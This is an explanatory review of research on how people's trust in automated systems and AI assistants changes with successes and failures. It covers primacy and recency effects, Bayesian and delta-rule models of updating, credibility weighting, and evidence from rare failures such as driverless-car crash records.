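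Drivers' trust recovered fully in *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025). Forty people drove a simulated automated car along 33 km of motorway and rated their trust eight times per drive. Twice on their third drive, the car swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. The severity of the failures may explain the different results, because a car that fails to react to a hazard is more frightening than one that swerves and then corrects itself. With 40 drivers, the researchers could also have missed a small permanent loss of trust.

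In this study, drivers watched the road more as soon as the car began to swerve and less as soon as the swerving stopped, but their trust took longer to return. Behaviour therefore doesn't necessarily change as slowly as trust ratings do.

Studies of trust in robots have mixed results. In *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration*, people's trust in a consistently reliable robot grew over five tasks, but only the increase from the first to the second was significant by itself. With a consistently unreliable robot, most of the individual decreases were significant. Trust in the reliable robot was already fairly high after the first task, which left less room for it to rise. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction*, a small experiment, trust changed in the opposite direction from usual, falling after a block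 of trials without errors and rising after a block with failures. It kept rising in the next block, so people may just have been getting used to the robot.

### Right answers first or wrong answers first

The same successes and failures may affect trust differently depending on their order. A primacy effect gives extra weight to the earliest outcomes, and a recency effect gives extra weight to the latest ones. Lee and Moray's equation implies a recency effect, because each trial's influence fades as new ones follow.

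Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested whether the order of a system's successes and failures affects trust. They showed people 40 photographs of insects, spiders and other arthropods. Each came with a name and a highlighted area, supposedly an image classifier's answer and the explanation for it. Nineteen names were right and 21 were wrong. Half the participants saw all the right names first, and the other half saw all the wrong ones first. Some had studied entomology at university for at least a year, and the rest knew little or nothing about it. The analysis covered 111 people, who rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

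Order made no significant difference to novices, who trusted the classifier fairly highly throughout and overestimated its accuracy. Experienced participants who saw the right names first began with high trust and lost much of it, while those who saw the wrong names first began with low trust that rose only slightly. This last group had the lowest average trust of any group across all eight ratings.

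That average is weaker evidence of primacy than it seems, because the order of outcomes would change it even if early outcomes got no extra weight. If someone gave every outcome equal weight, their trust would always equal the share of right names seen so far. With the right names first, their eight ratings would be 100%, 100%, 100%, 95%, 76%, 63%, 54% and 47.5%, which average 80%. With the wrong names first, the ratings would be 0% four times and then 16%, 30%, 40% and 47.5%, which average 17%. The averages are far apart even though both orders end at the same rating.

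The participants' estimates of accuracy after the last photograph are better evidence. Experienced participants gave higher estimates when the right names came first, so early outcomes seem to have weighed more. Equal weighting would have led to the same estimate in either order, and a recency effect would have led to a higher one when the right names came last.

Their comments suggest why. Of the 27 experienced people who saw the wrong names first, only 8 described an increase in trust. Eleven said they distrusted the system altogether, and 5 said their trust had decreased, although the classifier had improved from always wrong to always right. One participant noticed the improvement but thought the earlier misidentifications were "too scandalous" to forgive. Some people may therefore have noticed the later successes but decided they didn't make up for the earlier errors.

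Other experiments on the timing of failures have produced conflicting results, which Ebinger and colleagues attribute to differences in how researchers measured trust. One earlier study gave people a questionnaire after use and found that late failures did more damage. Another added up ratings during use and found that early failures did more damage. That total includes the low ratings throughout the recovery from an early failure but misses most of the recovery from a late one.

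Both results can come from the same process. Using the invented numbers from the pasteurisation example, suppose a person gives ten ratings and a single failure lowers the next rating by 2 points, with the loss at each later rating being 60% of the one before. If the failure comes just before the second rating, the total loss is about 5 points, but the last rating loses almost nothing. If it comes just before the ninth rating, the total loss is 3.2 points, but the last rating is 1.2 points lower. A researcher who adds up the ratings will conclude that early failures are worse, while one who uses only the last rating will conclude that late failures are worse.

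Ebinger and colleagues expected early failures to reduce trust more than late ones, because drivers would not yet understand the system well. This fits with work by Kraus and others on how information about malfunctions can keep trust stable. In the experiment by Ebinger and colleagues, some people experienced swerves near the beginning of the third drive and others near the end. Trust fell by 31% after early swerves and 35% after late ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .629). The experiment shows little effect of timing within a drive. Because even the early swerves came after a practice drive and two 15-minute drives, it doesn't test whether a failure in the first minutes of use would reduce trust more.

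### When reliability rises or falls gradually

Real systems may also improve or deteriorate gradually. Rittenberg and colleagues studied this by asking participants to decide whether blue or orange squares were more common in a picture where the ratio was 51 to 49. Participants received a recommendation from an automated aid before each decision. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points for 53 people and fell from 100% to 50% for 45 others. All participants rated their trust every ten trials and never learned whether an answer was correct.

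Trust in the deteriorating aid started high and fell after a delay. But trust in the improving aid also fell, and was still falling when the aid had become perfect. In a second experiment, 49 people started with a 70% reliable aid, which improved to 100% by the fourth block and stayed there. Their trust rose over those four blocks and then levelled off.

Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that an aid that starts at 50% reliability, no better than a coin toss, may lose people's trust for good, and that automation should be about 70% reliable before people start using it. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which aids improved performance only above roughly 70% reliability. Rittenberg and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but people with the 70% aid trusted it less during the first block than people with the 50% aid, which is the opposite of what one would expect if poor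 early performance had damaged trust. The two groups also came from separate experiments, so they may have differed in other ways.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, repeated the first experiment, but participants gave their own answer before they saw the recommendation and could then change it. This let the researchers measure dependence, the share of disagreements in which a person switched to the aid's answer. They analysed 40 people in each of the two groups. Trust did not differ between the groups (*p* = .82), did not change over the six blocks (*p* = .29), and did not develop differently in the two groups (*p* = .74).

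Dependence, however, rose by about two percentage points per block with the improving aid and fell by about three with the deteriorating one. Neither trend was significant by itself, but the difference between them was. The accuracy of people's final answers also followed the aid's reliability. Holland and colleagues conclude that dependence can change independently of trust.

That may be right, but people could produce these results without learning anything about the aid. Suppose they are right 70% of the time alone and switch to the aid's answer in 30% of disagreements, however reliable it is. Their final accuracy would be 64% with a 50% reliable aid and 79% with a perfect one, because the advice they accept is better. People could also switch more often as the aid improves, without noticing the improvement, if they feel less sure about their wrong answers. When a 50% reliable aid disagrees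 with them, their own answer is still right 70% of the time, but when a perfect aid disagrees, they are always wrong.

The lack of feedback is one reason trust might not follow reliability. A person who is right 70% of the time and never learns the correct answer can judge the aid only by how often it agrees with them. They would agree with a 50% reliable aid on half the trials and with a perfect aid on 70%. If the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, they would see agreement rise by only 20 percentage points.

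Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, therefore told another 80 participants the correct answer after every trial. They expected trust to follow reliability, but it again stayed flat in both groups. People who had started with the reliable aid reported higher trust throughout, including the later blocks, when their aid was worse than the other group's.

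This looks like a strong primacy effect, but the evidence is weaker than the reported *p* < .001 suggests. The test of the difference between the groups has 452 degrees of freedom, a number that reflects how many independent observations went into it. A test comparing two groups with 80 people in total would normally have 78. The analysis apparently treated repeated ratings from the same person as independent, which makes chance differences more likely to look significant. The difference between the groups may well be real.

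Flat ratings can also come from people who have stopped paying attention. Holland and colleagues recruited 139 people online for the 2024 experiment and excluded 59 whose own answers were right less than 56.7% of the time. Even people who pass such a check might answer the trust question out of habit in a session of 300 nearly identical trials.

### When do early or late outcomes weigh more?

These experiments differ in how often participants rated their trust, whether they received feedback, how much they knew about the task, and how suddenly the system's performance changed. Each difference could help explain why early outcomes affect trust more in some experiments and late outcomes affect it more in others.

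Asking people to rate their trust after every trial draws their attention to the latest outcome, so recent outcomes should have more influence on their ratings. People who give ratings less often may rely on a general impression they formed early. The difference between two experiments with feedback fits this idea. In the study by Yang and colleagues, a wrong recommendation lowered trust by about 4 points and a right one raised it by about 1.5. At those rates, ten trials with a 50% reliable aid would lower trust by 12.5 points, and ten trials with a perfect aid would raise it by 15. Holland and Neyedli asked for ratings every ten trials and found that trust barely changed over the whole session. But the tasks and participants also differed, and neither experiment varied how often people gave ratings. A proper test would show two groups the same outcomes and ask one group for ratings ten times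 as often.

Feedback matters because people have no reason to change their trust after an outcome they cannot recognise as a success or failure. But the 2025 experiment suggests that feedback alone is not enough. In the vessel-classification experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues, which also gave feedback, people's estimates did move towards the aid's changing reliability. The results may differ because asking whether one can trust a system is vaguer than asking how likely its next answer is to be correct, and people may have answered the vaguer question partly by thinking about automation in general.

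Expertise seems to work mainly as a substitute for feedback. Nobody told the participants in the arthropod study which names were wrong, but an entomologist could often tell. Nourani and colleagues point out that novices might show the same order effects if they could recognise the errors. Rittenberg and colleagues' results are consistent with this: reliability affected trust more among people who were more confident in their colour judgements, possibly because they felt able to judge the aid. Expertise may also affect trust because experts can see how bad an error is. An entomologist may find one wrong name for a butterfly understandable and another absurd, while a novice sees little difference between them.

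The speed of the change is the hardest of the four to judge. In the arthropod study, the classifier went from always right to always wrong, or the reverse, between one photograph and the next. Experienced participants who saw the right names first lowered their trust considerably, but those who saw the wrong names first mostly kept their low trust, so an abrupt change does not guarantee that people will revise their opinion. In the colour task, a step from 80% to 90% accuracy meant only one fewer error in every ten recommendations. People who compare the aid mainly with how it performed a few minutes ago could miss every such step, even though the total change was large.

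Primacy was therefore clearest when people could recognise errors and the early errors were serious enough to make them give up on the system. This fits the finding that failures lower trust more than successes raise it, but that asymmetry cannot explain primacy by itself. If every failure lowered trust by 4 points and every success raised it by 1.5, their order would not affect final trust, as long as trust stayed within the limits of the scale. Early failures must also make people discount later successes or stop paying attention to them.

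Recency effects are easiest to produce by asking about trust soon after a failure, before trust has time to recover. Dekarske and colleagues suggest that recency may also affect how people weigh a system's ability against its search strategy, but they did not test this separately.

How trust changes also depends on the particular cases. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a 2026 pilot study, clinicians, mostly nurses, judged AI recommendations for 21 fictional patients. Trust declined over one series of cases but stayed fairly stable over another. Participants also rated their trust lower for incorrect recommendations than for correct ones before receiving any feedback, so they could often tell from the case itself that something was wrong. A plausible error may reduce trust less than an obvious one, wherever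 it comes in the sequence.

### Laboratory sessions and everyday use

Most of these experiments were short. The 40 recognition trials in Yang and colleagues' laboratory study took about nine minutes, during which participants with the 70% aid saw twelve failures. Someone who uses an AI assistant at work might take weeks to notice twelve errors, and would meanwhile use it for different tasks, hear about it from colleagues and perhaps receive a new version. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a 2026 review, finds that studies of error timing conflict and calls for research on how these effects develop over longer use. It also raises the possibility of "AI error blindness", in which people see so many mistakes that they stop reacting to them. If that happens, the loss of trust per failure measured in the first 40 trials would be too high an estimate for an experienced user.

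The two-month cruise-control study by Beggiato and colleagues provides some evidence that trust levels off over longer periods much as it does in shorter experiments. But its drivers used the system on a fixed route at the researchers' request, whereas ordinary users can stop using a system after a bad experience and miss its later successes.

How trials convert into days is also unclear. In the example with a carryover of 60%, about 92% of the loss from a single fault is gone after five further trials. If recovery depends on the number of uses, a person who opens an assistant twenty times a day will get over an error the same morning, while someone who uses it once a month will need five months. If it depends on time, as the drift between sessions reported by Hunter and colleagues would suggest, both will recover at the same rate. Laboratory trials run seconds apart cannot distinguish between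 the two.

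## How quickly should experience outweigh prior information?

Judging whether people revise their trust too slowly or too quickly requires knowing how quickly they should. For estimates of reliability, the right speed can be calculated exactly if the system's reliability stays the same, cases are independent, and the user learns which answers were right.

The calculation treats prior information as a number of outcomes that the person has already seen. Someone who expects a system to be right 90% of the time, with a prior strength of 10, reasons as if they had watched it get nine cases right and one wrong. They then add the real outcomes to these imaginary ones and work out the share of successes in the total:

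estimate = (*S* × *m* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*)

Here *m* is the prior mean (the reliability the person expects), *S* is the prior strength, and *c* and *f* are the numbers of successes and failures so far. The formula comes from the beta-binomial model. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) uses it as a benchmark for people's estimates.

After *n* outcomes, one can also write the estimate as a weighted average:

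estimate = *S*/(*S* + *n*) × *m* + *n*/(*S* + *n*) × observed share of successes

The prior and experience have equal weight when *n* equals *S*, and the prior's weight falls to 10% when *n* is nine times *S*.

For example, two people might use a system that is right 75% of the time, one expecting 90% and the other 60%. If it is right in exactly 75% of the cases they see, their estimates change as follows.

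| Outcomes seen | Prior 90%, *S* = 10 | Prior 60%, *S* = 10 | Prior 90%, *S* = 40 | Prior 60%, *S* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| 10 | 82.5% | 67.5% | 87% | 63% |
| 40 | 78% | 72% | 82.5% | 67.5% |
| 160 | 75.9% | 74.1% | 78% | 72% |

When the priors are four times as strong, people need four times as many outcomes to reach the same estimates. With the weaker priors, the two people still disagree by six points after 40 outcomes because they started with different information, even though neither has made a mistake.

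Each new outcome also gets less weight than the one before. With *S* = 10, the first outcome moves the estimate about 9% of the way towards 100% or 0%, and the fortieth moves it only 2% of the way. A user whose opinion hardly changes after a year may therefore be learning correctly. The formula uses only the total numbers of successes and failures, so their order makes no difference. Primacy and recency effects are therefore both errors when the system never changes.

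### How strong should the prior be?

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* measured prior strength by asking participants, after they gave their prior for each task, what their estimate would become if the AI's next answer was right and what it would become if it was wrong. According to the formula, these two numbers should differ by 1/(*S* + 1). Someone who would go from 80% to 82% after a success and to 73% after a failure has a prior strength of about 10. People seem to find such questions hard, since only 440 of the 720 sets of answers gave a usable value of *S*. For most of the others, Biswas and colleagues assumed *S* = 10, and they repeated the analysis with 5 and 20.

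These questions measure how strong a prior is, but not how strong it should be. Insurers face that problem whenever they set a price for a customer with a short claims record. In credibility theory, the customer's own record gets the weight

*Z* = *w* / (*w* + *K*)

and the average for all customers gets the rest. Here *w* is the amount of experience with this customer, and *K* does the same job as *S*. It equals the variation due to chance within one customer's record, divided by the real variation between customers.

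For automation, this means a prior should be strong if similar systems perform alike and weak if they differ a lot. If comparable assistants are right 80% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points between assistants, the right prior strength for a new one is about 10. If the standard deviation is only 4 points, it is about 99.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applies credibility theory to Waymo's driverless taxis, using data on 648 crashes and about 116 million miles in four American metropolitan areas. Even with this much data, each area's own record got a weight of only 0.12 to 0.46. Jang also argues that an insurer should rely more on data from places with similar streets and pedestrian traffic. Data from downtown Phoenix, for example, may be more useful for estimating risk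 in downtown Austin than in Phoenix's own suburbs. This approach is sensible, but Jang calculates that detecting an advantage over simpler methods would require data from about twelve cities.

A prior can be useful even when it is wrong. Someone who ignores prior information and judges the 75% reliable system by ten outcomes is typically off by 14 percentage points through luck. Someone who starts at 90% with *S* = 10 is typically off by 10 points, because the prior reduces the influence of luck by more than it biases the estimate. After 40 outcomes, the typical error is about 7 points without a prior, 6 points with *S* = 10 and 8 points with *S* = 40. A mistaken prior therefore does lasting harm mainly when people hold it too firmly.

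If the prior comes from a published test, the test can add at most its number of cases to the prior's strength, *S*. A test on 200 cases exactly like the user's own would justify adding 200. Usually the cases differ somewhat from the user's, or the manufacturer chose them, so each should count for less than one outcome the user has seen.

### When the system may change

The beta-binomial formula gives the first outcome as much weight as the latest, which makes little sense if the system has changed. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) lists several causes of change, including sensor noise, cyberattacks and new surroundings. Bad weather, for instance, can reduce the reliability of software that keeps aircraft apart. Updates are another cause. Jang points out that the population of human drivers changes only gradually, whereas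 each software release can change a driverless car's risk overnight.

The delta rule is a simple way to let old evidence fade. After each outcome, the estimate moves by a fixed fraction *a* of the gap between what the person expected and what happened:

new estimate = old estimate + *a* × (outcome − old estimate)

After each outcome, the delta rule moves the estimate a fixed fraction *a*, the learning rate, of the way toward 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. After *n* outcomes, the starting value has a weight of (1 − *a*)^*n*, however much evidence supported it. The beta-binomial estimate follows the same rule, except that its learning rate falls with every outcome. Gao and Lee's model of trust, as described in a review by Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, has the same form as the delta rule, with the user's current belief about the automation's capability in place of the outcome.

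The next table compares three learning rates, all within the range that Strickland and colleagues fitted to people's estimates in the vessel task. The third column gives the typical error due to luck once the starting value has little effect. The last column assumes that a person correctly estimated a system's reliability at 95% before it dropped to 55%, and gives their average estimate 20 outcomes after the drop.

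| Learning rate | Outcomes until the starting value's weight halves | Typical error if reliability stays at 75% | Estimate 20 outcomes after a drop to 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 3 points | 88% |
| 0.03 | 23 | 5 points | 77% |
| 0.35 | 1.6 | 20 points | 55% |

A person with the lowest rate still thinks highly of a system that has become little better than a coin toss. Weighting all outcomes equally would be even worse, because after 200 outcomes at 95% and 20 at 55%, the overall share of successes is still 91%. The highest rate solves this problem, but the estimate is then about as noisy as an average of the last five outcomes, so it swings widely even when nothing has changed. It also wastes good prior information, since at a rate of 0.35, a manufacturer's test on thousands of cases would have less than 1% of the weight after eleven uses.

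According to *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, people should learn faster from experience when a system's true reliability changes quickly, and more slowly when individual outcomes are noisy. But a single surprise looks the same in both cases. When a usually reliable assistant gives a wrong answer, the error may be an ordinary one or the first sign of a bad update.

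If changes are rare but abrupt, no constant rate works well. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* illustrates this with a fictional stock whose average price jumps from $10 to $20. A delta rule with a fixed rate predicts the price well before the jump and badly just after it. It would be better to learn slowly while everything seems normal and quickly when a change is likely. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment* describes a model that does this by setting the rate to

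*a* = Ω + (1 − Ω) × τ

where Ω is the probability that a change has just happened and τ reflects how uncertain the learner still is about the current situation. If a change is certain, the rate is 1 and the learner discards everything they knew before the latest outcome. That is reasonable for prices. With right and wrong answers it would be too drastic, because the new estimate would be either 100% or 0%, so it makes more sense to go back to a weak prior.

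Suppose an assistant has been right 95% of the time, and there is a 1% chance that last night's update reduced its accuracy to 55%. An error is nine times as likely if the update was bad (45% versus 5%). One error therefore raises the probability of a bad update from 1% to 8%, a second in a row raises it to 45%, and a third raises it to 88%. The user's trust should fall only slightly after the first error but sharply by the third.

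Prior information matters here even for someone with years of experience. A user who reads in the release notes that the company replaced the underlying model might start with a 20% chance that the update is bad. A single error would then raise it to 69%.

### When failures are rare

A user can learn a lot from ten or forty outcomes about a system that fails in a quarter of cases, but very little about one that fails once in a thousand. A system that fails in 1% of uses has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 uses without a failure. After 300 uses without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore still about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. In general, the upper limit after *n* uses without a failure is about 3/*n*. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three and apply it to side effects that never occurred during a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings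 of investigating safety signals* explains.

A failure rate of 1% may be fine for a spelling checker. But if a failure does a thousand times as much harm as a success does good, the system is worth using only if it fails less than about once in a thousand uses. Establishing this from experience alone would take about 3,000 uses without a failure, or more than eight years at one use a day.

For cars, the numbers are far larger. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The required number of miles is

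*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

where *C* is the confidence level and *R* is the probability of completing a mile without a fatality. The result is 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years, and one person driving 10,000 miles a year would need 27,500 years. Measuring a fatality rate at that level to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock note that safer cars are harder to assess, because they provide fewer failures to count.

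Individual riders have to rely on records that combine many people's trips. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with its estimate of 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Among riders who had each taken 500 five-mile trips, 99.8% would have experienced no injury crash at Waymo's rate, and 99.1% would have experienced none at the human rate. A clean personal record is almost equally likely at either rate, so it provides hardly any evidence about which one is correct.

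The beta-binomial formula leads to the same conclusion. If a manufacturer has tested a device on 10,000 representative cases and found one failure, a user can start with *m* = 99.99% and *S* = 10,000. After three years of daily use without a failure, the published test should still get 90% of the weight. The user's own record alone could not rule out a failure rate 27 times the published rate.

A single failure during those three years would be more informative than all the successes. It would nearly double the estimated failure rate, although it would lower the estimated reliability by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. The published figure could still be right, since at that rate about 10% of users would see at least one failure in three years. But fewer than 1% would see two or more, so a second failure would give a user good reason to doubt that the test applies to their own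 device or circumstances.

### Unrepresentative cases and invisible errors

A published record deserves this much weight only if it covers the conditions the user will face. Analysts have pointed out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Their record is therefore poor evidence of how they would handle an unmapped country lane.

Even an average over cities can hide differences between them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but more than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's own figures, which run to June 2026, show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two analyses count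 different crashes over different periods, so both may be correct. Still, someone in Austin in 2024 had reason to be cautious about applying the overall figure to local trips.

Personal experience can be just as unrepresentative. Suppose an assistant answers 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones correctly, and a user has asked it 90 easy questions and 10 hard ones. The user will have seen about 91% correct answers, which is a poor guide to the next hard question. Only the 10 hard questions provide direct evidence about that one, so a prior about hard questions with *S* = 10 should still have half the weight. Counting all 100 outcomes would reduce its weight to 9%.

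If the user has never asked a hard question, the prior should keep nearly all its weight. Similarly, the cruise-control drivers studied by Beggiato and colleagues had no good reason to forget the limits they had only read about, because driving in other conditions gave them no evidence that the system could cope with the situations where those limits applied.

More experience doesn't help with errors that the user never notices. If a system is right 75% of the time and its user notices only 40% of the errors, it will seem to be right 90% of the time. Further use will only make the user more confident in that estimate. A user who kept a prior of 80% would be closer to the truth. This is why participants in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* saw the correct answer after every trial. Without that feedback, the study could not have distinguished poor learning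 from a failure to notice the AI's errors.

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial finds no harmful effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for such effects, how many patients they studied, and for how long. Users who have never seen a system fail could ask themselves similar questions.

### How many uses are enough?

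The number of uses after which experience should outweigh prior information depends on how much evidence supports the prior, how much similar systems differ, and how often the system changes. It also depends on how rare and serious failures are, whether past cases resemble the next one, and whether the user can recognise errors.

A reasonable standard is that experience should outweigh the prior once *n* is greater than *S*, as long as *n* includes only outcomes relevant to the next case. Someone may have used an assistant 400 times, but only 80 times for the kind of task they are about to give it. If 30 of those 80 uses came after the last major update, and the user checked the answer in 12 of the 30, *n* is about 12. Twelve outcomes are just enough to outweigh a prior worth ten, but far too few to outweigh a good test of the current version on 200 similar tasks.

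## How do people actually revise their estimates of reliability?

On average, people move their estimates of a system's reliability in the right direction, but not far enough. Yet they react strongly to whatever the system did last. The best evidence comes from the vessel-classification and AI-assistant experiments, in which people gave a new estimate after every outcome.

### The vessel-classification experiments

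Hutchinson and colleagues ran three experiments with 260 undergraduates at the University of Western Australia. For each decision, a student sorted a highlighted vessel into one of six categories and said how confident they were. They then saw the aid's recommendation, accepted or rejected it, and learned whether they and the aid had been right. Finally, they used a slider to estimate the aid's reliability.

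The aid's reliability changed without warning in every group except one. The table gives its reliability over each run of 40 decisions.

| Experiment and group | 1–40 | 41–80 | 81–120 | 121–160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, high start | 90% | 75% | 75% | – |
| 1, low start | 60% | 75% | 75% | – |
| 2, constant | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2, high start | 95% | 55% | 95% | 55% |
| 2, low start | 55% | 95% | 55% | 95% |
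| 3, large drop | 90% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| 3, medium drop | 90% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 3, small drop | 90% | 70% | 90% | 90% |

Estimates were lower than the true reliability and lagged behind each change. Students who had been through a period of low reliability gave lower estimates even when the aid was highly reliable again. Students were more likely to accept the aid's advice when they thought it was more reliable than their own classifications, but after a period of low reliability, their estimates and their acceptance of advice diverged.

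Students also gave clearly higher estimates just after the aid had been right than just after it had been wrong. Giving recent outcomes some extra weight is sensible when reliability can change, but in this task it was misleading from one decision to the next, because the experimenters fixed how many decisions the aid would get right in each set of eight or ten. If the aid was due to get six out of eight right, in random order, then after an error the next answer in the same set had a 6/7 (86%) chance of being right. After a right answer, the chance was only 5/7 (71%). A student who had worked this out would have raised their estimate after an error. Students did the opposite, so they probably had the habit of following the latest outcome before the experiment.

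### Which learning rule fits best?

Strickland and colleagues reanalysed these estimates to find what kind of learning could produce them. They excluded 20 students who had apparently not engaged with the slider, then fitted eight rules to each remaining student's series of estimates. They fitted each student separately because an average over many students can follow a smooth curve that fits no individual student's estimates.

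| Rule | How a person would form an estimate |
|---|---|
| Bayesian | Combine a prior with all outcomes so far, giving each outcome equal weight |
| Delta rule | Move a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome |
| Two-kernel delta rule | Keep a slow and a fast running estimate, and report the fast one when they differ a lot |
| Single memory | Recall one past outcome, most likely a recent one, and answer accordingly |
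| Last or average | Sometimes go by the latest outcome alone, and otherwise by the average of all outcomes |
| Matching patterns | Recall what happened after similar sequences of successes and errors |
| "If it ain't broke, don't fix it" | Keep the same estimate until the evidence against it is strong, then make a large change |
| No learning | Give the same estimate throughout, apart from random variation |

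A rule with more adjustable numbers will nearly always fit better, so Strickland and colleagues compared the rules by the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = *k* × ln(*n*) − 2 × ln(*L*)

Here *k* is the number of adjustable values, *n* is the number of estimates a person gave, and *L* is the probability of those estimates under the rule with its best-fitting values. A lower BIC is better. The two-kernel delta rule has two more adjustable values than the ordinary delta rule, so for a student who gave 160 estimates, it has the lower BIC only if it makes those estimates more than 160 times as probable as the ordinary rule does.

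The two-kernel delta rule had the best total score in seven of the eight groups. In the low-start group of the second experiment, the single-memory rule scored best, but one student with unusual answers was responsible for much of that result. Without that student, the two-kernel rule scored best there too.

The ordinary delta rule did fairly well, usually coming second, but no single learning rate could produce both main features of the data, the large effect of the latest outcome and the slow adjustment to lasting changes. At a rate of 0.35, an estimate is 35 points higher after a success than it would have been after an error, but it covers almost nine tenths of a lasting change within five outcomes, much faster than the students did. At a rate of 0.03, the estimate follows lasting changes slowly, but the latest outcome makes a difference of only 3 points.

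The two-kernel rule combines a slow and a fast updating rate. The average fitted slow rate was between 0.01 and 0.04, depending on the group, and the average fast rate was between 0.11 and 0.44. People typically switched to the fast estimate only once it differed from the slow one by about 30 percentage points.

For example, suppose someone has a slow rate of 0.03, a fast rate of 0.35 and a threshold of 30 points, and both running estimates stand at 90%. After one error, the slow estimate is 87% and the fast one 59%. The difference is just below the threshold, so the person reports 87%. After a second error in a row, the estimates are 85% and 38%, and the person reports 38%. If the aid is then right, the fast estimate rises to 60%, the difference falls below the threshold, and the person returns to the slow estimate of 85%, only 5 points lower than before the errors.

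This is a crude version of learning slowly while everything seems normal and quickly when a change is likely. It is crude because the slow estimate is not updated to match the fast one when people switch to the fast one. Someone who had correctly concluded that the aid had changed would not go back to 85% after one right answer.

The slow rate can also explain why a bad period had lasting effects. In the large-drop group, the average fitted starting value was 84% and the average slow rate was 0.04. With those values, the slow estimate would be about 89% before the drop and 41% at its end. It would recover to only 81% after 40 decisions with a 90% reliable aid, and to 88% after 80. Students may also have held the earlier errors against the aid, but slow learning alone would lower their estimates for a long time.

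### Are the fitted starting values priors?

The instructions in the third experiment gave the aid's past reliability as 90%, but the average fitted starting values in its three groups were 77%, 80% and 84%. In the second experiment, whose instructions did not mention reliability, the averages were between 67% and 74%. Students may have only partly believed the instructions.

The slider's limited range cannot explain the shortfall from 90%, because the fitted values already account for that range. But the model does not distinguish a low starting belief from a pull towards the slider's 50% mark.

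The first experiment provides stronger evidence that the starting values are not pure priors. They averaged 78% for students who began with a 90% reliable aid and 58% for those who began with a 60% reliable one. Students could not have known from the task which aid they had before they saw the first outcome, so the fitted values must partly reflect what they saw later. Strickland and colleagues found that the model slightly exaggerated the difference between these groups on the first decision.

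When learning is slow, the starting value continues to influence later estimates. At a learning rate of 0.01, it still has 67% of the weight after 40 outcomes. The fitted starting value therefore reflects all 40 estimates, not just the first. Asking people for an estimate before the first outcome measures the prior more directly.

### Updating at half the Bayesian rate

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, 240 participants completed ten trials each in grammar (where the AI assistant was right 30% of the time), travel planning (60%) and picture questions (90%). On each trial, they either answered themselves or delegated to the assistant, then received feedback and gave a new estimate of its accuracy.

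Participants' answers to the hypothetical questions about the assistant's next outcome gave the prior strength *S*. From it, the researchers calculated how much each estimate should change:

Bayesian change = (outcome − previous Bayesian estimate) / (*S* + *t*)

where *t* is the number of outcomes seen so far, including the latest. Someone who starts at 70% with *S* = 10 should go up by 2.7 points after a success on the first trial and down by 6.4 after a failure.

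The study then compared actual changes with these Bayesian ones. People changed their estimates by about half as much as they would have under the formula. The slope, which would be 1 if the two changes matched, was 0.52 (standard error 0.06) in the tasks where people's answers to the hypothetical questions passed the strictest checks. It was between 0.47 and 0.49 when the analysis included more people and assumed a prior strength of 5, 10 or 20 for those whose answers were unusable.

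The agreement between the assumed strengths provides limited reassurance, because the assumption applied to only 216 of the 656 series of estimates in that analysis. For the other 440, *S* came from the participants' own answers. This also affects what the slope means, because the required change on the first trial is the one these participants had predicted. A participant who said that one error would lower their estimate from 70% to 50%, but then lowered it to 60%, counts as updating at half the Bayesian rate. They may have learned too little from the error, or overestimated beforehand how much it would affect them.

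Still, the estimates were meaningful, because participants who thought the assistant was more likely to be right delegated to it more often, especially in grammar.

### Estimates that did not move

Later in 2026, Biswas and colleagues reanalysed the same data and found that the half-rate average combined two very different kinds of response. After 67.3% of trials, people gave the same estimate as before. Only 23.6% of changes were five percentage points or more.

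The overall slope in the reanalysis was 0.494. It rose to 0.682 when the researchers left out the series best described by a no-learning rule, and to 0.949 when they included only trials on which the estimate changed. The 95% confidence interval for this last figure, 0.831 to 1.081, included the Bayesian value of 1.

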